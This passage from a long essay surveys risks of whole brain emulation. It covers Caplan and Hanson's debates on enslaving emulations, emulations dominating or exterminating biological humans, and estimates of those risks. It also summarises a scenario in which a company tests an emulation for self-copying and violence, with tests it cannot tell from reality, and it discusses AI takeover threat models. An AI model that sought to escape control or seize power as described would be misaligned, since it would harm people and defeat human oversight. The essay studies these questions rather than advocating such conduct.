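One estimate comes from a two-day workshop that the Singularity Institute, a Californian group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, held after its 2011 conference. A thread on the forum LessWrong, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, quotes the workshop's report as giving "a roughly 14% chance of win" if AI written from scratch came before emulation. The other 86 per cent covers every outcome under that condition that the participants would not have counted as a win, whether emulation came later or never. Their best guess was that humanity should not speed up work on emulation, but they acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had collected their opinions.

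Polls at similar meetings were vaguer. Anna Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 conference. The vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do most kinds of mental work. Someone who thought emulation would cut the risk of disaster from 90 per cent to 80 would have voted the same way as someone who expected a cut from 5 per cent to 1. Another informal poll, by the Future of Humanity Institute in January 2011, received 35 replies, a response rate of about 41 per cent. It asked about human-level machine intelligence in general, so its results for emulation can't be separated from the rest.

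Later discussions produced scenarios more often than numbers. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop where researchers debated whether emulation would reduce or increase the risks from AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, suggested there that an emulation might gain an advantage by giving up part of its humanity. Discovering this would be dangerous in a competitive market, but no one in Wiley's summary gives a probability for it.

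The 2026 forum post on emulation and the AI transition gives a very simple estimate of how much emulation could reduce existential risk. By this estimate, spending $100 million on emulation before AGI arrives would reduce the risk at a rate of 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars, or by about three in a million in total. The post does not consider whether emulation might create dangers of its own, which could easily outweigh a gain that small.

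Zach Freitas-Groff uses a method closer to Caplan's in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He estimates the chance that superhuman AI will drive humans extinct from the frequency of loosely similar events. His estimates range from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on which events he uses. However, he considers AGI of any kind.

| Source | Event | Condition | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
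| Caplan, 2016, *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* | Expropriation of biological humans within a calendar year | Emulations live as Hanson describes | About 40% | Guessed hazard, compounded |
| Caplan, 2016, Econlib | Emulations emerge within a century | None | 1% | Personal judgement |
| Caplan, 2016, Econlib | World economy starts doubling monthly | Emulations emerge | At most 1 in a million | Personal judgement |
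| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster of any kind | None | At least 25% | Personal judgement |
| Singularity Institute workshop, 2011 | A "win" for humanity | AI written from scratch comes first | About 14% | Group opinion |
| Freitas-Groff, undated | Human extinction by 2070 | Superhuman AI | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 | Base rates |

Only the first row concerns a catastrophe caused by emulations, and its estimate is part of an argument against Hanson's account rather than a forecast by someone who accepts it.

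This shortage has several likely causes. The outcomes overlap, so an estimate means little until its author decides whether comfortable people with no political power count as victims. Every estimate also depends on assumptions about speed, numbers, character and law. Sandberg, in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, mentions the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a story more convincing as it gains details even though each detail makes it less likely. If a scenario has ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, all ten will be right only about 11 per cent of the time. An author who knows this may prefer not to give a single figure.

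The people best placed to estimate the risks were also working on other questions. Sandberg modelled when emulation would arrive, and Eckersley and Sandberg compared policies. Professional forecasters have little incentive to make such estimates, because forecasts of what happens after emulations arrive can't be scored before then.

### Base rates from species and inventions

A base rate is the frequency of an event in a group of similar cases. Forecasters often start with one and then adjust it for whatever is unusual about their case. For emulations, this would at least replace Caplan's guess with an observable frequency, but it is hard to decide which cases are similar.

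Freitas-Groff looks at what share of other species went extinct after a much more capable one appeared. His examples include large animals that died out after humans reached their continents and island birds that invasive mammals wiped out. The share ranges from zero to 67 per cent across his measures, with a weighted average of 6.7 per cent. The geometric mean, which gives less influence to the largest values, is 0.5 per cent, about a thirteenth of the weighted average.

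For emulations, it is unclear even which species to compare humans with. Most mammal species have survived humans so far, but our closest relatives, the other human species such as the Neanderthals, are all extinct. One could argue that these relatives are the better comparison because emulations would take over humans' occupations, as modern humans presumably took over the Neanderthals' hunting grounds. But emulations would need electricity and cooling rather than food, and humans, unlike any of these species, could own shares, hire lawyers and have relatives among the newcomers.

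Freitas-Groff also counts inventions that seemed threatening when they were new. None has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero, but it would be rash to conclude that the next one is perfectly safe. He therefore starts from a standard statistical assumption under which n harmless inventions leave an estimated chance of extinction of

0.5 / (n + 1).

Eighty harmless inventions give about 0.6 per cent, and seven give about 6 per cent. His own results run from 0.61 to 6.33 per cent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether someone counts nuclear weapons as one invention or lists the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile separately. He presents his figures as a rough starting point and accepts that opponents could trade comparisons indefinitely. The comparisons also suggest a larger loss of control than of life. His averages run from about 16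 to 26 per cent for the share of current human resources that AGI would control, and from about 0.03 to 4 per cent for human extinction. With emulations, too, displacement and expropriation seem more likely than extinction.

### Base rates from conquered peoples

Conquered peoples resemble retired humans more closely than animals do, since they had property, laws and the ability to bargain. Their fates varied widely. The indigenous peoples of North America lost most of their land, and a large majority of them died, mainly of disease. Within twenty years of 1066, the Normans had taken nearly all the great English estates, but English peasants stayed where they were. The Western Allies occupied much of Germany in 1945 and let most Germans keep their homes and firms.

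A historian could estimate a base rate from such cases by listing every occasion when a much stronger people gained power over a weaker one and counting how often the weaker people lost most of its property within a century. The list would probably exaggerate the danger, because chroniclers record conquests more reliably than long periods of uneventful trade. Most conquerors were also foreigners, while emulations would emerge within the same legal system as the people whose property they might take. Wealthy minorities may be a better comparison in that respect. Uganda's Asians had lived under the same laws as their neighbours for decades when Idi Amin expelled them in 1972 and gave their businesses to his supporters.

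Even a perfect count would leave open the largest uncertainty, which is whether the danger to biological humans builds up in calendar time or in the time that emulations experience. Suppose a count showed that half of all such peoples lost most of their property within a century (an illustrative figure). In calendar time, the same rate gives biological humans an annual risk of about 0.7 per cent. If the danger builds up in the experience of emulations running 1,000 times faster, one calendar year contains ten centuries, and the risk for that year is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. We can't tell from history which is closer to the truth, because conquerors have always lived at the same speed as the people they conquered.

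## Critics' charges of slavery and domination, 2016 onwards

Caplan's 40 per cent figure assumes that emulations are free to rob biological humans, but he expects hardly any emulations to be free. In July 2016, after several weeks of argument with Hanson over *The Age of Em*, Caplan wrote that a large majority of emulations would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". Other critics of the book feared instead that emulations would dominate biological humans, who might live comfortably only as long as emulations let them.

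### Why Caplan expects slavery

Caplan begins by arguing that humans evolved sympathy for one another because it helped them cooperate, and that they feel much less of it for anything else. He concludes that most people would not regard emulations as human, and the law would not treat them as human either. Biological humans would also decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. With no moral or legal barrier, these first owners would do whatever was most profitable.

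Caplan (2016) argues that an employer's only selfish reason to treat workers better than slaves is ignorance of what they can do. He points out that a master who threatened to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine-tenths of them. An owner of emulations, however, could run a few dozen copies of one worker, threaten them with death unless they excelled, and then demand the same performance from every other copy under threat of pain.

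In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson tried to state this position as Caplan would, and Caplan (2016) graded the attempt. Caplan agreed that sympathy has a huge influence on how people treat one another. He expected emulations to fare worse than other mammals, and about as well as videogame characters. His evidence was the television series *The Twilight Zone*, in which characters change their attitude as soon as they learn that somebody is a machine.

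One of Caplan's readers objected that fiction is very weak evidence, and that people in other stories feel guilty about hurting machines. An emulation could also arouse sympathy by pleading in the voice of somebody's sister. But slave owners heard their slaves plead, knew they were human and kept them enslaved, so Caplan could be right about slavery even if he is wrong about sympathy for machines.

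### What an owner would gain

Hanson based his answer in *The Future of Slavery* on the economic literature. He divides the ownership of a person into control over her pain, her actions and her income. In mines, galleys and cotton fields, masters controlled all three and relied on pain. Enslaved domestic servants and artisans often made many of their own decisions and kept some of their earnings, and a few bought their freedom. A debtor has more liberty because she can choose her job and her home, though she owes money. Hanson argues that the milder arrangements suit complex work better, and that free people accept them voluntarily. If an emulation has borrowed money to buy her computer, her lenders can collect much of what an owner would without having to guard her.

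This shows that slavery might not increase output, but owners care about profit. Caplan replies that a worker's credible threat to quit greatly affects how she and her employer divide the proceeds. In the illustrative table below, an emulation costs $2,000 a year to run, and slavery cuts the value of her work by 40 per cent.

| Wages | Worker | Value of her work | Her wage or running cost | Left for the firm |
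|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Free | $10,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| High | Enslaved | $6,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Near subsistence | Free | $2,500 | $2,100 | $400 |
| Near subsistence | Enslaved | $1,500 | $2,000 | −$500 |

While wages are high, the firm doubles its profit by enslaving the emulation, even though she then produces much less. The high wage here is four times her running cost, the top of the range Hanson forecasts for almost all jobs. Once competition has driven down wages and the price of her work, slavery loses money. Firms would therefore be most tempted to enslave emulations early on, while legislatures were still deciding what an emulation was. A law passed then to allow it might remain in force after slavery stopped being profitable.

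Hanson also appeals to history, writing that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) replied that Hanson's review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. The figure for the South is too low. The 1860 census counted about 4 million slaves among the 12 million inhabitants of the slave states, and slaves were the majority in South Carolina and Mississippi. On Jamaica's sugar plantations in the eighteenth century, nearly all the labourers were slaves.

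The supply of slaves also limited slavery in the past. According to Hanson, slave populations usually dwindled between wars because children took too many years to repay the cost of raising them. He acknowledges that copying emulations removes this limit. If the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill every job where slavery was profitable.

### Driving skilled workers by terror

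Whether slavery is profitable depends on how well frightened people work. In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, Hanson imagines a galley boss who can whip the idle oarsmen if he can see each man row. If he can see only the ship's speed, he must punish the whole crew or nobody. If he learns only when the ship arrives, chance affects the result far more than one man's effort does.

Suppose that under close watch an idle oarsman has a 90 per cent chance of a whipping on each voyage and a hard worker has a 5 per cent chance. Over 100 voyages, hard work spares him 85 whippings. If the boss sees only the arrival time, the chances might be 50 and 49 per cent, and hard work spares him one. To restore the incentive, the boss would need a punishment 85 times as bad, and he would inflict it on almost half of the men who had done their best. (These numbers are illustrative.)

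Skilled workers are even harder to coerce, because they know things about the job that their bosses don't. They can use this knowledge to work less hard or get better terms, a gain economists call an information rent. Resentful workers can also do damage that nobody will trace to them. Caplan's test copies would reveal a worker's general ability, but Hanson replies that most information rents in complex jobs come from local facts, such as what a particular customer wants. Copies would also diverge as they trained for different work.

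Caplan objects that research on motivation mostly studies people who are free to quit. His counterexample is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose leading scientists could not flee, worked in fear of death, and produced a bomb quickly. He accepts that Soviet labour camps were unproductive, but says their main purpose was to crush enemies.

The Soviet atomic bomb shows that terrorised people can do difficult science, but not that terror made them better at it. The Soviet scientists took about four years from Hiroshima to their first test, with the help of stolen American designs, and Stalin rewarded the project's leaders with money, cars and country houses. The Americans had taken about three years with scientists who could leave, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did in 1944. Stalin could also measure success unusually clearly, because a test would show whether the bomb worked.

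Clear results would be rarer in a firm whose emulated workers ran a thousand times faster than its human owner. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey compared checking on a typical emulation once a day to supervising sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. Emulated overseers could check more often, but they would need to be motivated too, and McCluskey expected them to sympathize with the emulations they supervised.

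Hanson's argument is stronger for management, original research and other work that takes an emulation years, while Caplan's is stronger for short jobs with results that can be checked, such as translating a contract. An owner could give ten copies the same contract, compare their work, and delete them all before they had time to plan sabotage. Copying also lets an owner punish workers unjustly at little loss, because he can delete nine-tenths of them and replace them from a file the same day. Since *The Age of Em* forecasts that many tasks will take about an hour, Caplan's argument may apply to a large part of Hanson's economy.

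### Docility and consent

Caplan expects owners to avoid most of these problems by choosing people who like to obey. He points out that slave owners used to pay to send rebellious slaves to "breakers", an expense that docile slaves would have spared them. In the audit described in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he said that emulations would be upset only by disappointing their masters and would form groups only when told to.

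Hanson answers that if docility were worth so much, rebellions would have to be frequent and expensive, which would be a reason not to keep slaves. If rebellions were rare, an owner would do better to choose workers with initiative. Personality researchers group docility with passivity, which is associated with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive in most jobs. Hanson found no data on docility in studies of slave prices in the American South. But those studies found that buyers paid more for a slave with a guarantee against running away, which suggests they valued obedience.

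Hanson's other defence, in *Caplan Debate Status*, is that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned would expect to wake up to decent treatment, or somebody would have to kill them against their will. He expects these people to be successful professionals with other options and good lawyers. This is a real objection to Caplan's picture of owners who copy whomever they like.

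Consent is a weak safeguard for later emulations, though. A volunteer's contract might not bind a thief who stole her file or a foreign government that bought it. Hanson himself expects that scans of the most promising young children would soon follow, and children can't meaningfully consent to a procedure that destroys their brains.

### Owners who can edit their workers

Both men mostly treat the emulation's mind as fixed and ask how to motivate it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, thinks owners would alter the mind itself. Hanson allows for a few crude adjustments, and Alexander observes that psychiatric drugs already make such adjustments in people. Software versions of these drugs could act on one small region of the brain and would have no bodily side effects.

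Two possibilities worry Alexander most. A software stimulant could keep a worker's attention on the task, and her employer could raise the dose if she began to daydream. Employers might also control the circuits that produce pleasure and motivation. Hanson expects slavery to be rare, but Alexander considers it much less abject than having someone else control one's reward centre.

But a reward switch would not solve the problem of the galley, because an employer who couldn't tell good work from bad would often reward the wrong copy. The stimulant has a similar limit, because an emulation could concentrate on a task and still do it badly. Hanson's argument would fail only if engineers could make an emulation care about her employer's aims for their own sake. She would then use everything she knew for the employer's benefit, and the information rents would disappear. Engineers would need a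 much better understanding of the brain than Hanson assumes to do this, although trial and error on copies might achieve some of it.

Such a worker might be very happy, but she would still be dominated, like the slave of the kindly master in Pettit's example. Her contentment would also remove the most obvious sign that anything was wrong.

### Self-ownership and vulnerability

An emulation could be in this position even if the law gave it full rights. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, warns that anybody with access to the system running an emulation can erase or change its mental states. Its survival depends on hardware it may not control, and someone could copy it illicitly without its knowledge. Even an emulation that the courts recognised as a person might not own the scan it came from, and whoever owned the scan could start another copy without asking it.

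In *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski adapts a definition that makes this kind of dependence easier to measure. In the extreme case, one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, only he can provide it, and he is free to withhold it. She becomes less vulnerable if more independent people can provide it, if she needs it less, or if rules limit his freedom to refuse. An emulation whose only host can switch her off for any reason is close to the extreme case in all three respects.

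To work out when it is acceptable to create such a being, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also implant a device that lets one man, Balthasar, change the child's mood, intelligence and personality, or kill the child instantly. Chomanski thinks accepting the offer is permissible if everyone in Balthasar's world can be relied on to act justly, but not if they are all selfish and enjoy cruelty. Real people are somewhere in between, so he concludes that the ethics of making emulations depends mainly on the institutions that restrain their owners.

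Pettit's theory implies a different answer about the just world, because the child would live at Balthasar's discretion however well Balthasar behaved. One could reply that a just man would destroy the controls at once, in which case Chomanski and Pettit could agree. But an emulation's host can't give up the controls so easily, because somebody has to maintain the computer.

Chomanski recommends several competing institutions rather than one central authority. For emulations, this could mean a right to move to a rival host. But an emulation who moves may leave a copy behind and can't easily check that the old host has deleted it, so she may not escape a cruel host as fully as a biological worker escapes a cruel employer by quitting. Competition would protect her only if hosts could run her file without being able to read or keep it, and the encrypted processors now on sale can't yet ensure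 this.

### An emulation called Emma

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, by the philosophers Adam Bradley and Saad (2025), gives the most detailed recent account of corporate ownership. In their story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She starts as an average of many brains rather than a copy of one person, and none of the volunteers expects to wake up as Emma, so Hanson's argument from consent doesn't apply to her.

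OpenMind has to make sure that Emma is safe. It puts her in virtual worlds, lets her believe she has escaped, and watches whether she tries to copy herself or kill her enemies. If she does, the engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and repeat the test. They also test whether bereavement and betrayal make her dangerous. At one stage she lives through about 10 million years in just under two calendar years. OpenMind eventually sells her to the public, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

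Bradley and Saad stress that the story is not a forecast. They use it to identify ten wrongs that such a company could easily commit:

- creating her as a mere instrument
- destroying many of her copies
- causing her to suffer
- deceiving her
- brainwashing her
- spying on her thoughts
- exploiting her labour
- confining her
- stunting her abilities
- denying her any political voice

Most of these wrongs are also safety measures. If OpenMind told Emma which situations were tests, it would learn little about how she would behave when she wasn't being tested.

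They reject several ways to excuse the company. OpenMind couldn't just make Emma a willing servant, because it can't write in her values at the start and has to shape them through years of manipulation. Her consent wouldn't excuse it either, because the process that produced her consent would have begun without it, and the consent couldn't be informed when her training depends on deceiving her. Paying her wouldn't be enough, because she would still have no other employer and might not be able to spend the money. The company might argue that a rival would treat her worse, but if every company reasoned that way, they would create the race they feared.

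Caplan could reply that Emma feels nothing, since he wrote that emulations would suffer no more than paper in a shredder. That is why he thinks his scenario would be a great outcome for humanity. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put at least a 50 per cent probability on Emma's being conscious and having moral interests. They think it unreasonable, on present evidence, to put less than 1 per cent on her having interests comparable to an ordinary person's. If a trillion emulations lived as slaves, a 1 per cent probability would mean an expected 10 billion victims, more than the number of people now alive.

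Their list of ten wrongs doesn't include domination, which would remain even if OpenMind stopped committing all ten, because the company could start again whenever it liked. Ending the domination would mean taking away the company's power to pause, edit and copy Emma at will. But humans would use those same powers to stop her if she turned out to be dangerous. Making emulations more secure against their owners therefore makes biological humans more reliant on the emulations' good behaviour.

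### Biological humans in a wildlife sanctuary

The sociologist Steve Fuller thinks that even well-behaved emulations might leave humans with a poor sort of life. In a review for the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*, which Hanson quotes at length, he compares Hanson's retired humans to protected species in a sanctuary. The emulations might give them only a fairly painless existence in something like their natural habitat. Fuller doubts that the emulations would let humans keep remaking themselves, as people did in the modern period when they left their habitats and eventually their bodies.

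This is an objection to paternalism. An animal in a well-run reserve may be healthier and safer than it would be in the wild, but the wardens decide how far it can roam. Fuller isn't sure that humans could count on even this much care. Language set our ancestors apart from other primates, and he suspects that emulations, as they changed, would similarly struggle to understand human needs and might neglect them.

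Hanson replied that he had imagined humans as retirees who share institutions with everyone else, not as animals kept in a reserve. Nobody would forbid them anything, and they would live far from the emulations' cities because they couldn't afford to live closer. Unlike a protected animal, a retiree who dislikes her neighbourhood can sell her house, sue the council or vote against it.

Fuller's own suggestion is a "zoopolis", a society whose laws formally include other species. Applied to humans among emulations, this would be closer to Hanson's shared institutions than to a sanctuary. Unlike animals, which would rely on people to speak for them, humans could make their own demands, at least if the emulations gave them time. But if only emulated lawyers were fast enough to enforce humans' legal rights, humans would be almost as dependent as the animals.

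Hanson also thinks humans are more likely to reject emulations than the reverse. He writes that when people imagine stepping into a *Star Trek* transporter, only half regard the person who steps out as themselves, but when they imagine stepping out, nearly all regard the person who stepped in as themselves. By analogy, he argues, emulations would recognise their human ancestors, while many humans would not recognise emulations as their descendants.

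How dangerous an attitude is depends on how much power its holders have. One of Hanson's readers objected that, after a brief transition, emulations would be so much more capable than humans that they could do far more harm to humans than humans could do to them. Hanson agrees that with enough further change emulations could come to see humans as we see animals.

### Can people who own everything be dominated?

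Caplan thinks this concern for humans in Hanson's world is silly. Returning to his comparison with shareholders, he writes that rank-and-file workers don't dominate a firm's owners, and that nobody pities the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling the cars.

If the workers at General Motors seized a factory, however, the shareholders could call on police and judges who don't work for the company. In Hanson's economy, emulations do nearly all the work, presumably including most policing and judging, so human shareholders' property would be secure only if the emulations chose to protect it. Alexander describes humans in this world as a "doddering Neanderthal aristocracy", rich enough to spend on a cheeseburger what could keep thousands of emulations in luxury for life, and dependent on the rule of law to keep their wealth.

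Wealth doesn't prevent domination. Some Jews in medieval England were rich enough to lend to the Crown, but kings could tax them almost at will, and in 1290 Edward I expelled them all. They had been at the Crown's mercy even while it protected them. People who own everything are in the same position if someone else can take it from them at any time.

It isn't obvious that anyone in Hanson's world would have that power. His emulations belong to rival clans and firms, and the others might oppose a clan that tried to rob humans. Domination requires a particular agent with the power to interfere. If it were enough that emulations could rob humans by all agreeing to do so, everyone would always be dominated, since any ten people could rob an eleventh. A parliament of emulations that could abolish property rights by a simple majority would qualify, as would a clan that ran the police, but competing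 clans under a constitution that none of them could change alone might not.

Chomanski's scale of vulnerability can also apply to humans. They would be most vulnerable if one clan supplied all their electricity, food and police, and less so if several rival clans did. They could reduce their dependence further by keeping some farms and power stations that people could run without help. This would cost them part of their income and would not protect them from an army.

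Caplan's own forecast avoids the difficulty because his emulations own nothing and obey. Human freedom then depends on keeping the emulations unfree, and humans are safe only while the emulations obey. Hanson's shared institutions could keep either group from dominating the other, but only if each group can use them against the other.

### Is extermination a form of domination?

In October 2016 Caplan and Hanson debated at the Soho Forum, a New York debating series, whether robots would eventually dominate the world and leave humans unable to earn wages. Caplan (2016) later complained that Hanson had used "dominate" in a very weak sense, roughly to mean being the most important part of something. Hanson had said that tractors already dominate agriculture, and had denied that Mark Zuckerberg dominates Facebook. In Caplan's view, the emulations in Hanson's book would dominate in every dictionary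 sense, including having power over others.

He then reported that Hanson had admitted to a 30 per cent chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation, and called this "domination in its most horrifying form". Hanson commented under the post that he had meant at most 30 per cent, and that he wasn't sure what he had said in the live debate. He gave no calculation for the figure, but it is a rare estimate of the risk of extermination rather than of the loss of property.

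Alexander mentions that there would be pressure to "liquidate" humans and take their things, and Fuller writes about neglect, but neither calls extermination a kind of domination.

Caplan's description fits part of the event. If emulations could kill all biological humans whenever they liked, humans would be completely dominated, even if the emulations never did so. Killing them would be the most extreme use of that power, because it would remove every option they had, but it would also end the domination, since the dead are under nobody's control. People can be freed from slavery, and their children may be born free, but extermination is irreversible. The loss of billions of lives is a further wrong that a theory of freedom doesn't account for.

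Humans could also die out without anyone dominating them. If two clans went to war, neither might be able to control what happened to the humans caught between them. Emulations might also ruin human farmland with the heat from their cities without realising it. They would not be dominating the farmers in Pettit's sense, because they would be unaware of their power. A strong constitution could reduce both domination and the chance of deliberate extermination. People would need distance, shelters and stored food to survive a war or a ruined climate, but these would not free them from domination.

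## Whether replacement by emulations would be a loss

In June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the age of emulations, and an age of emulations that ends in human extinction within a calendar year. Hanson protested that his book was about facts and that his values had no bearing on its quality. He then took the question to be about the value of the entire future, with 0 as the worst case and 10 as the best.

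| Future | Hanson's rating |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally | 2 |
| Humanity reaches the age of emulations, with a decent chance of continuing further | 5 |
| The same, but biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

Caplan wrote on Econlib that he had expected and feared this answer. He thought it explained the book's "disinterest in mankind" and treated human extinction as "a minor cost of progress". In his view, even an infinite population of emulations would not make up for such a disaster. He was sure that Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knew, and could not understand why Hanson felt no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future.

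Hanson replied that it made no sense to accuse him of indifference. The total value of the future is so large that an event that lowers it from 5.0 to 4.9 on a scale of 0 to 10 does huge harm. If the full scale were worth a million billion good human lives, for example, a drop of 0.1 would equal the loss of 10 trillion, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive.

This answers the charge of indifference but leaves Caplan's main complaint standing. Since 4.9 is far above 2, Hanson's ratings favour a future where emulations arrive and biological humans soon die over one where humans live on without AI. They also put a low price on human survival. Imagine a safety measure that would certainly save biological humans but carried a probability p that emulations would never arrive. If Hanson averages his ratings by probability, the measure is worth taking only if

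5(1 − p) + 2p > 4.9,

which means that p must be below one in thirty.

The ratings cover only how good the outcomes are, not what people may do to bring them about. Hanson could prefer an outcome rated 4.9 to one rated 2 and still think it monstrous to kill people to achieve it, which partly explains the horror that puzzled Caplan.

In *My Questions For Bryan*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked critics to judge his forecasts by their accuracy and scope, whatever value they placed on the scenario. That is fair for most of *The Age of Em*, but the book also suggests subsidising related technologies to hasten the transition, and that advice depends on values. Baum called this position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous" because the book hardly discusses whether creating emulations would be good.

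One of Caplan's readers asked how terrible it would be if everyone woke up tomorrow inside a computer, mentally unchanged, and robot bodies cost almost nothing. The question helps identify what people disagree about. Someone who sees little wrong with this scenario does not object to losing biological bodies as such. Any objection she has to replacement must be that emulations might not be conscious, that they might not be the people they were copied from, or that most people would die without being copied.

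### Would emulations be conscious?

Hanson told Caplan that his horror made sense only to people who thought a creature had to be made of atoms with exactly eight protons (oxygen, which makes up most of the body's weight) to matter morally. Caplan's position doesn't require that belief. He thinks emulations would feel nothing, and if so, even an infinite number of them would add nothing of value to a world without people.

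Baum was more cautious in Scientific American. He argued that consciousness gives people the emotions and experiences that make life worth living, and that these could be lost forever if unconscious emulations replaced humans. He accepted that emulations might be conscious, since according to some theories consciousness arises from interactions between parts of the brain, and an emulation might have the same interactions. But the science is unsettled, and Baum argued that the chance that emulations would not be conscious is itself a reason not to upload anyone. Even conscious emulations might feel different emotions from ours because of their hardware, and those emotions might be less pleasant.

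Baum's argument is a stronger objection to replacing humans with emulations than to making emulations. If emulations turn out to feel nothing, replacing humans with them would end human experience and leave nobody to discover the mistake, whereas biological humans living alongside them would still have plenty of experience.

How much the doubt should weigh also depends on how good the human future would otherwise be. Hanson gave no rating for a world without consciousness, but suppose that it is 1. If q is the probability that emulations are conscious, replacement beats his human future without AI when

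4.9q + 1(1 − q) > 2,

or when q is above about 26 per cent. Someone who rated the human future at 4 would need q to be above 77 per cent. Two people could therefore share the same doubts about consciousness and disagree about whether to go ahead.

Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, think such doubts are mistaken. In their view, a program with the same organisation as a brain would have the same experiences. Another of Caplan's readers, Peter Gerdes, compared replacing brain cells with chips to replacing limbs with artificial ones. But he assumed that the chips would produce the same experiences, which is the point in dispute.

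A fuller version of the argument doesn't assume this. In it, a surgeon replaces a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals. The patient talks and acts as before throughout, so if her experience faded, she would go on insisting that it hadn't. Functionalists find this too strange to believe. But the question is hard to test, because if her experience did fade, nobody could tell from her behaviour.

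In *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) reject functionalism and call mind uploading incoherent. They regard experience as a fundamental feature of reality, but think a separate conscious subject exists only where a system keeps itself distinct from its surroundings by continually producing its own parts, as living bodies do. A machine that did this could in principle qualify, but a computer depends on others for its parts and power. They argue that just as a simulated storm doesn't get the computer wet, even a detailed simulation of a living brain wouldn't create a conscious subject.

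A functionalist can answer that a simulated calculator really does add. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition, so neither example settles the question. The paper's conclusion also depends on idealism about the external world, which is an unpopular theory. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which only 6.6 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards idealism, although Bekkers and Ciaunica's version may not be what the respondents had in mind. Functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness, but had only 33 per cent support. When the survey asked about future AI systems in general, 39 per cent thought some would be conscious and 27 per cent rejected this.

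One can doubt that emulations would be conscious without accepting idealism. Bekkers and Ciaunica point to integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a physical pattern of cause and effect that standard computers lack. If that theory is right, an emulation might be conscious on a brain-like chip but not in an ordinary data centre, although it would behave identically in both. An owner who moved it to cheaper hardware could then end its experience without anyone noticing. Bostrom feared that competition would lead to minds being redesigned in ways that removed enjoyment, but in this case enjoyment could disappear without any change to the minds' programs.

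### Would the people who were copied survive?

Even if emulations are conscious, the people they were copied from may be dead. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 54 per cent of philosophers at least leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is death, and 27.5 per cent towards the view that it is survival. The split was much closer for a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, at 40 per cent for death and 35 per cent for survival. Doubts about whether a program can be conscious probably explain part of the difference.

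People who work in biostasis, the preservation of human bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later, are more optimistic. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 of them and found that 73 per cent at least leaned towards regarding emulation as genuine revival, while 23 per cent at least leaned against it. The respondents were conference speakers and people from their professional networks, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that they are likely to be unusually hopeful.

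Asking the emulations whether replacement was a loss would not help, because each would report the opinion its original held before the scan. As one respondent pointed out, a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic, and one of a sceptic would be upset to find itself running on a computer.

In Hanson's scenario, whether a person survives as their emulation affects the fate of very few people, because most emulations are copies of about a thousand people. If nobody else had been scanned when biological humans died out, only one person in eight million would survive under even the most generous theory of survival. If everyone had been scanned, whether eight billion people had died or none had would depend on whether that theory was correct.

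Advocates of emulation also disagree about what happens when a copy ends. According to McKenzie and colleagues, some think each copy immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending it is a death. Others take a view close to Parfit's and would sometimes accept deletion if the memories persist. On the first view, if ten billion emulations each made and ended one short-lived copy in a calendar day, more people would die that day than in the extinction of biological humans. Someone with the first view might rate the age of emulations well below 5, even if no biological humans were harmed.

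### Can new lives make up for the deaths?

Hanson's figures of 5 and 4.9 are for the same emulation society with and without biological humans. The emulations' lives exist in both cases, so they don't compensate for human extinction, which is simply a loss. They do matter in comparing 4.9 with 2, because only the 4.9 future contains them.

A rough calculation shows how the emulations' experience could outweigh the deaths. If eight billion people die with an average of forty years left, they lose 320 billion years of life. A hundred billion emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that many years in about 28 hours. For someone who simply adds up good experience, wherever it occurs, this would make up for the lost years.

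Many people reject this way of counting. A parent who kills one child can't make up for it by having two more, and Hughes had told Hanson in their earlier debate that only existing people have rights. But if it is no loss when possible people are never born, it is no loss when future generations of biological humans are never born either. The harm of extinction would lie in killing the people alive at the time, and there would be little to regret if everybody lived out a full life and chose not to have children.

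Caplan has written a book in favour of having more children, so he is unlikely to say that new lives have no value. His claim that no number of emulations could mitigate human extinction therefore seems to depend mostly on his belief that they would be unconscious. If he came to think that emulations felt as much as humans do, he could still condemn the killing and grieve for the dead, but he would find it harder to explain why an infinite number of happy lives made the future no better.

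### Is humanity extinct if only emulations remain?

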